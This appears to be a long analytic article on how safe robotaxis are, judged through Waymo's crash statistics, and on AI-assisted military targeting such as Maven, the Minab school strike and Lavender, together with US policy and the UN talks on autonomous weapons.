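*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It addresses the reporting problem by adjusting the robotaxi figures rather than the human ones, removing any robotaxi incident that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

Companies sent NHTSA 1,692 records covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped those on private property, those with a person driving and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736 with usable descriptions. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 159 cases, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

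Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The overall result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. The 736 incidents include 372 with driverless Waymos. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would make it 88% lower. The researchers cautiously included the doubtful cases. Reports that robotaxis crash more often than people may be based on figures that include scratches no human driver would have reported.

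Results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The two human benchmarks also differ most in San Francisco. Human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the one Teoh and colleagues used. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the dense city. The fivefold difference is still a concern because Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco relies on the higher figure.

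A comparison deliberately biased against Waymo can avoid this problem. Waymo's rate for all injury crashes, including those not reported to the police, is 0.67 per million miles. That is 55% lower than the uncorrected IIHS rate of 1.49 for human drivers across all four areas, though the periods and the mix of cities don't quite match.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies its own mileage, and IIHS used Waymo's figures too. Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluations for reasons like this. But at the benchmark rate, human drivers would have 183 injury crashes in about 49 million miles, so the conclusion would change only if Waymo were overstating its distance more than fivefold.

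A better objection is that 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS analysis were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. Among the occupied cars, 15 of 33 crashes involved an injury or might have, compared with 6 of 31 among the empty ones. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, the 81% reduction would shrink to roughly 74%. Waymo also reports an 82% reduction in crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

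The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. About 30% of US road deaths involve a driver over the alcohol limit (Potter, 2026, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). A sober, attentive driver therefore has less to gain from a robotaxi than the average driver does.

Sober drivers crash less than average, but it's hard to measure how much less because nobody records how many miles they drive. In the survey by Shariff and colleagues, the median American rated their own driving as equivalent to having 34 crashes for every 100 that average drivers have. Waymo's figure for injury crashes is 18, so even a driver as good as that median self-rating would, on average, be safer with Waymo on the streets it covers.

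Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and sensors. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles tested whether this explains the difference. Compared with all human drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people in recent cars that had modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Liability claims also take account of fault, which crash counts don't. (Waymo carried out the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, NBC Bay Area reported.)

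The results apply only to the kinds of driving in the data. Waymo has begun using freeways but has too few miles on them for a comparison, and the cities in its analysis get hardly any snow. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to start operating driverless cars in Denver, which gets a lot of snow.

### City streets as a whole

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) objects that streets in Waymo's cities haven't become safer. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths went from 26 to 27. (The article calls the rise in injuries 2.6%, but its own numbers make it 0.4%.)

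A small fleet could not have changed these totals much. In 2024 Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while people drove about 10.5 billion on the ordinary roads of the wider urban area, nearly 800 times as far. Waymo's share is larger within the city and has grown since, but one would expect flat totals even with a safe fleet if it does little of the driving. The totals are still good evidence against the claim that robotaxis have already made the city's streets safe.

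Robotaxis could also add to traffic, partly by driving around empty, and so cause extra injuries. Their injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so they would increase the total number of injury crashes only if fewer than 18 of every 100 miles they drove replaced miles that people would have driven. That seems unlikely for a taxi service, though it could happen if most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the bus.

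### Other companies

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the middle of March 2026, but it removes almost all the important details from its reports, including the description of what happened. Without the mileage, it's impossible to judge Tesla's record, since two crashes could be excellent over ten million miles or terrible over a hundred thousand.

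Waymo's record can't fill this gap, because Tesla's cars rely on cameras while Waymo's also use radar and laser sensors, and the two companies use separate software. Miles that Tesla owners drive with Level 2 assistance can't fill it either, because the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was once Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, although Cruise had driven less than a million miles. In the IIHS analysis, Cruise's cars were the main cause of 22% of the crashes they were in, compared with 16% for Waymo's, but with so few crashes the difference could be due to chance.

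In China, Apollo Go says its cars have driven more than 118 million driverless miles. The government publishes no crash data, so outsiders cannot judge whether those miles were safe.

### Why the death rate is still uncertain

Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026) reports that 1.10 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven in 2025. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. At the 2025 US rate, they would have been involved in about three deaths.

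News articles and crash reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos in that period. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing down to turn, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist fell into the road in front of another car and later died in hospital. (There doesn't seem to be an official tally, so two may be too low.)

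Two deaths instead of three is a reduction of a third, but weak evidence of greater safety, because a fleet with the average death rate would have two or fewer about 42% of the time by luck. It would have none over the same distance about one time in 20, so even zero deaths would only just have been convincing evidence that the fleet was safer than average.

The table gives the range of true rates that would fit each count, using the usual 95% standard.

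| Outcome | Expected | Recorded | True rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 | 2 | 92% lower to 142% higher |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% lower |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 79% to 85% lower |

(The ranges treat the expected numbers as exact, so they are a little too narrow.)

A small number of crashes can still show a difference in safety if human drivers would have had far more. The driverless cars had three serious crashes where people would have had 58, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. It could easily explain why there were two deaths rather than the three expected with human drivers.

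The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, since it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, not vehicles involved. The IIHS data are a closer match because they cover ordinary roads in the areas where Waymo drives. On those roads, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that works out to six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's two is a stronger result against this benchmark than against the national one, but a fleet of average drivers would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

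If Waymo's true death rate were half the national average, it would need to drive about two billion miles to have a good chance of proving it. At its mid-2026 pace, that would take roughly another nine years, although a growing fleet would get there sooner. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately, but its low rate of serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths.

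### The Cruise accident and its concealment

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA, which later put the company under a consent order for failing to report the crash fully. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the month of the crash, and the company took its driverless cars off the road. General Motors eventually gave up on robotaxis.

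A human driver started the accident, but Cruise was responsible for the concealment, which may have done more lasting damage to trust. The concealment also matters for Waymo's statistics, because Waymo, like Cruise, reports its own crashes. A company would struggle to hide a death or serious injury, which usually brings the police and an ambulance. Minor injuries would be easier to leave out, so regulators need a way to check for them.

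### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo driverless car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child, And Now The NHTSA* (2026).

Waymo says its car detected the child at once and braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США* reports Waymo's estimate that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car's fast reaction probably spared the child a much worse injury, since a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

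But Waymo's estimate measures only how well the car reacted once the child appeared, not how cautiously it was driving beforehand. A careful person who saw double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down. The collision was 40 feet outside a zone with a 15 mph limit. Braking from 17 to 6 mph removes as much energy as stopping from about 16 mph. So if the Waymo had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard, it would probably have stopped in time.

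### Passing school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In Austin, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened inquiries. Waymo issued a software recall over the problem in December 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*.

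These incidents affect Waymo's crash rate only if the car hits something, just as a person could run red lights for a year and keep a clean crash record by not hitting anyone. Counting crashes works well for common dangers, which soon produce enough crashes to measure, but badly for a rare danger to a small group, such as children getting off a bus, because the first recorded crash could kill a child. Regulators are right to act on the violations before a crash happens.

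### Mistakes that people would not make

Most people who had just run someone over would not pull over with the person still under the car, because they would hear screaming or guess that someone was there. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A human driver would have moved. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because a Cruise car had pulled over with a person trapped under it. No single rule works in both cases, since a car should stay still when someone is trapped under its body but move when its wheel is on someone's foot.

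Many of Waymo's other mistakes also involve stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't ready for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck had back pain. Waymo's published crash rate excludes this crash because nothing touched its car.

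A broken leg is no worse for the person hurt if a machine's strange mistake caused it. Ordinary human errors look less serious than they are because everyone is used to them. If driverless cars injure 18 people through strange mistakes where human drivers would have injured 100 through familiar ones, preferring human drivers means accepting 82 extra injuries.

Strange mistakes do matter when they make past safety records a poor predictor of future safety. Cars running the same software can all fail at the same moment, unlike human drivers. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, China, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

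Waymo estimates that its fleet of some 4,000 cars prevents one serious crash about every eight days, or roughly 46 a year. A faulty update that caused one car in 87 to have a serious crash on the same day would cancel a year of that benefit. Nothing like this has happened to Waymo, and the company can limit the danger by sending each update to a few cars first. But the average crash rate over past miles can't show how likely such a failure is.

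Unfamiliar behaviour also makes it harder for other people to protect themselves. Drivers and pedestrians constantly guess what a car will do next, and they guess wrong when one stops for no visible reason. This may contribute to some of the rear-end crashes that seem to be entirely the other driver's fault.

### Permission to drive

The United States has no federal driving test for robotaxis. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver and another from its Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Some other states require much less.

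In Britain, a vehicle needs government authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 before it can drive itself on public roads. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services. A taxi-like pilot also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

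The Act requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. That standard is harder to meet than the average for all drivers, which includes drunk ones, and harder to check. Official mileage figures don't separate careful drivers from careless ones, so nobody knows how often a careful driver crashes per mile. British regulators will have to judge robotaxis partly by tests and simulations that check, for example, whether the car would slow down before a child ran out.

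## What has AI done to the choice of military targets?

AI has made choosing military targets much faster. It is unknown whether the choices are also more accurate, because armies don't publish anything like the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file. The best-documented mistake is the American bombing of a primary school in Iran in February 2026. It began with a database entry about ten years out of date, and people approved the strike, but officials who investigated it also blamed overreliance on AI.

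### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google worked on it but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

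A site can get into Maven in two ways. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, can find it in satellite pictures, drone video and radar. This is most useful for new or moving objects, such as a missile launcher on a truck. Or the site may already be in a database. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a list of thousands of potential enemy locations and assigns an agency to keep each entry up to date, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

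Each source of targets has its own typical error. Computer vision may mistake a bus for a missile truck. A database entry may go out of date when the army moves out and someone else moves in.

Commanders can ask Maven for a list of all targets of a particular kind, ranked by importance, such as radar stations or senior officers. Anthropic's language model Claude, which joined the system in late 2024, helped produce these lists, partly by scanning and summarising documents. Maven also proposes a unit, a munition and a direction of attack. After the strike, it goes through the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes, according to Klare.

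Military lawyers are supposed to review each proposed target on the list, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, is supposed to approve it before anyone fires. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

They may not have long to make it. A former head of the US agency that runs Maven's computer vision said that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). He also said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 people who chose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to check 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. (Many of those decisions dismiss something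 as not being a target, and these probably need less checking.)

Maven's computer vision works much better in some places than others. Airwars reports that snow, thick foliage and decoys cause errors, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape. The first models sometimes scored below 10% in unfamiliar terrain. Today's models are presumably better, but there don't seem to be any published figures for them.

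### Weapons that select their own targets

Maven only recommends targets, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own after launch.

Radio jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to want drones that need no operator, because a jammed drone without its own guidance usually crashes or misses. In one common solution, the pilot picks a target on the video feed and software steers the drone over the last stretch after the link fails. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, since a person selected the target, although nobody may be able to call it off in the final seconds. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U goes further and finds and selects targets by itself.

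Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites a Reuters report that weapons with autonomous features have also raised concern in Sudan and the Middle East. These weapons vary in how much they do without a person, and wreckage rarely shows how much a particular weapon did alone. As a result, there is no reliable count of the people autonomous weapons have killed. Much more is known about software that recommends targets, and most of that knowledge comes from one strike.

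### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to fetch them, but the next missile hit that room.

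Counts of the dead range from 150 to 180. Within days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Iranian state media gave totals of 168 and 175, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions Iranian claims of up to 180. Just Security's figure is at least 165, and Klare's is more than 170. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

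The most detailed count is one of the lower ones. Minab's prosecutor said in April that 156 people had died, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The prosecutor listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. A UN fact-finding mission later counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two American strikes that day, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The other strike killed 22 people in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. (Centcom denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.)

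An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed any count, and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The warning about the count is fair, since nearly all the totals come from Iranian officials. But the doubt about the boys is weak, because the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, and The Washington Post interviewed a father who lost two sons there, aged seven and eight.

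### An entry nobody corrected

The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, Iran walled it off from the base and gave it its own entrances. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls and a football pitch. The DIA's database still listed the building as part of the base.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, Centcom officers reportedly worked out the strike coordinates from the DIA entry without checking it against recent images.

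The old entry then went into Maven with the other potential targets, and Maven recommended the school as one of the targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing such lists and working out how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this in minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's investigation. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

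Few people remained whose main job was to look for civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon set up a programme in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack, and ended it in 2025. Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. At 15 minutes per target, one person would have needed 250 hours to review the first 1,000 targets, while ten people could have done it in about three working days.

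A review like that might still have missed the school, but anyone who compared the entry with a new satellite picture would have had a decent chance of noticing a playground.

The UN mission gives a somewhat different account of the intelligence. It found that the United States acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, since a tip about a commander would have seemed more believable if the database already listed the building as a naval facility.

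### Blaming AI, then people, then both

In the days after the strike, critics blamed AI. The Pentagon's recent public falling-out with Anthropic encouraged this, as did news reports of Claude's use in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

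Within two weeks, unnamed officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite pictures of thousands of sites, and even an internet search would have turned up the school. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on American target lists for years, so nobody needed computer vision to find it.

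In September, officials from the Pentagon's own investigation again raised the role of AI, telling the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

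After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. It has already caught some anomalies. The feature supports Albergotti's claim that software can find this kind of mistake. It also suggests that, on the day of the strike, staff were relying on a check that Maven didn't perform.

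No public evidence suggests that an AI classified the school as a military building. The wrong label was older than Maven, and officers approved the target. A military can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map.

That doesn't rule out Maven as a cause, though. Maven ranked the school as a target for the first day, and it allowed a small staff to prepare far more targets than they could have examined closely. The strongest evidence against it would be proof that a slower process would have caught the error. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 shows that a person could catch it, but the entry also went uncorrected for years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry.

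Most Americans want a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and at Minab a human did. But that approval could not catch the error if everyone was reading the same entry. A lawyer, a commander and a program do not provide independent checks when they all rely on one record. Just Security notes that a lawyer who reviews a target using old DIA data will not discover that the data are old.

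### Findings and delays

On 17 September 2026, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, because American forces knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

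The Pentagon hasn't published its own report, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force its release.

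No report has been published, so even basic facts are open to dispute. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a senator as saying there was no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to know for a fact. Yet in March the Pentagon's chief AI officer described to a Palantir conference how Maven goes from identifying a target to striking it.

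Until the report appears, the September account relies on unnamed officials, who may have had reasons to emphasise some causes over others. It is less awkward for a commander to blame software or old data than the decision to hit 1,000 targets in a day.

### Lavender and 37,000 names

In April 2024, the magazine +972 described Israel's Lavender program, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. The program scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage it had marked about 37,000 as potential targets. Someone still had to decide how high a score made a person a target. Lowering that threshold produces more targets, but the evidence against each additional one is weaker.

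One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and told reporters that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", a remark Airwars also quotes. According to +972, the check often consisted only of confirming that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

The magazine also reported that the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Some had a loose connection to an armed group and others had none. Checking whether a target is male would catch very few of these errors, since any wrongly marked man would pass the check.

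The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the figure of 3,700 is not a death toll. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the program had marked correctly. Because many strikes hit homes, those deaths could easily outnumber the deaths of people marked by mistake.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify suspected terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This is hard to reconcile with the officers' account, although part of the disagreement may be about wording. A database that combines many sources could produce a score for each person, and the army could sincerely call that score a tool for analysts. But the time analysts spent on each target, whether 20 seconds or two hours, is a factual question,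 and outsiders have no records to check.

Nobody has published the share of targets that Israeli analysts got wrong without Lavender, so even if the 10% is accurate, it doesn't show that the program was worse than they were. If they were wrong 15% of the time, Lavender made fewer errors per name. But analysts working by hand could hardly have produced 37,000 names so quickly. If they had produced 5,000, a 15% error rate would have meant 750 people wrongly named, far fewer than the 3,700 implied by a 10% error rate for Lavender.

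### Could AI spare civilians?

Optimists argue that AI can process more information than any team of analysts, and that much civilian harm happens because somebody had information but didn't use it. Minab is a good example. A program could compare every entry on the list with the latest satellite pictures every night, a task that would bore a human checker. A drone with nobody on board can also stay near a building until people come out, while a soldier under fire may have to shoot before knowing who is there.

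Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, where rare, shocking accidents can hide a lower overall number of deaths. Palantir says its technology protects civilians and helps prevent wars by deterring enemies.

The comparison with cars is limited because faster targeting can lead to extra strikes, while a safer car mostly replaces another car on a trip that someone wanted to make. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If only one target in 1,000 were a mistake like Minab, there would have been about 13 such mistakes.

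Maven's computer vision arrived in Somalia in December 2017, after training on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The monitoring group Airwars counts alleged American strikes in Somalia and the civilians reported killed in them. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses those records to compare the two years before Maven with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Deaths per strike can be calculated from these figures.

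| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mainly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes, and about 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, but would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25.

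The rise in harm per strike is weaker evidence than it looks because there were so few strikes. The change from 1 in 7 to slightly more than 1 in 5 could easily be chance, and one very deadly strike can raise the average number of deaths considerably.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could explain the whole increase. Shabibi acknowledges other causes, and claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

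A strike in Syria shows how AI could add to the harm even when it identifies objects correctly. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm in the attack, said the vehicle was carrying him and two friends, all farm labourers, home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

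Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the people in it as a threat, which could not have happened if nobody had noticed the vehicle. Finding more objects spares civilians only if someone also correctly judges what those objects are, which is often harder.

The reply about volume depends on the assumption that an army with fewer targets would do less damage, but such an army might instead use artillery, send in ground troops or fight for longer. If 13,000 strikes ended a war that would otherwise have lasted another year, they might have saved civilian lives overall. This is difficult to show for any particular war, and an army that can find targets easily may also be more willing to start a war.

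### Why no public data settle it

A fair test would compare the number of civilians killed in strikes with and without AI, in the same war and under the same rules. The public can't make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and in at least one case it could not find out whether AI was used.

In February 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer said that month that machine learning had helped to identify targets for the strikes. The military later acknowledged unintentionally killing Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed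 him was one of the 85 its technology officer had described.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't cover the technology used to choose targets. So even a complete set of published assessments would not show how AI has affected those choices. Some of the necessary records may already exist, because the agency in charge of Maven's computer vision puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence. The military could record in each strike file whether such a label was present.

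Casualty figures are also getting scarcer. Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Groups such as Airwars have to rely on local news, social media and relatives, and can rarely learn from them how an army selected its target.

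Armies have a good reason to keep secret how they find targets during a war, but that reason is much weaker for hiding whether a strike several years ago involved AI.

### US policy and the Anthropic dispute

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. Under this rule, an officer who decides where and when to launch a radar-hunting weapon may have exercised enough judgment without approving a particular target. Judging by the polls, most Americans would want a stricter rule.

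The dispute with Anthropic was about who sets such limits. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without a person involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law and its own rules already governed these uses, and that a private supplier should not veto military decisions.

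In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Its lawyers pointed out that the military had reportedly used Anthropic's tools in an attack on Iran within hours of the administration's first moves against the company. By May, Klare reports, the military had barred Anthropic from providing services and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

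The Pentagon had good reason to object to a supplier's veto. Elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army fights, and commanders need to know that a tool will remain available throughout a war. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Treating the supplier as a security risk goes well beyond that, and is hard to reconcile with relying on its product to bomb Iran.

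Anthropic could not have prevented a strike like Minab by winning the argument. Its conditions covered fully autonomous weapons, but Claude's part in Maven was decision support, which the company had permitted. Replacing Claude with another company's model does not correct old database entries either.

### The talks in Geneva

After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Government experts have two years to draft a text. They will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

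Some delegates objected to a mandate to "negotiate" an agreement, so the conference settled on "develop", Yeni Şafak reports in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate "watered-down". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

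About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The talks fall under a 1980 convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a rule that all the others support. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an agreement. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, so separate treaty talks could plausibly start there if the Geneva talks fail. But the resulting treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

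The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and restricting the rest. Such a treaty would largely answer the objection that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, while still allowing a ship's autonomous gun to shoot down missiles.

The strongest treaty now under discussion would not cover Maven or Lavender. Bot Mutiny notes that the UN talks define an autonomous weapon as a single system that both selects and strikes a target, and target-recommendation software doesn't strike anything. The treaty would therefore not have applied to the attack on Minab.

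## Does keeping a human in charge work?

Most Americans want a person to approve lethal force, and most patients want a doctor to have the final say over AI. But human approval did not protect the school in Minab. In experiments, people who check a machine's work catch some of its errors, miss many and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reviewers make decisions safer only if the errors they catch outweigh the ones they introduce.

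### Following wrong advice

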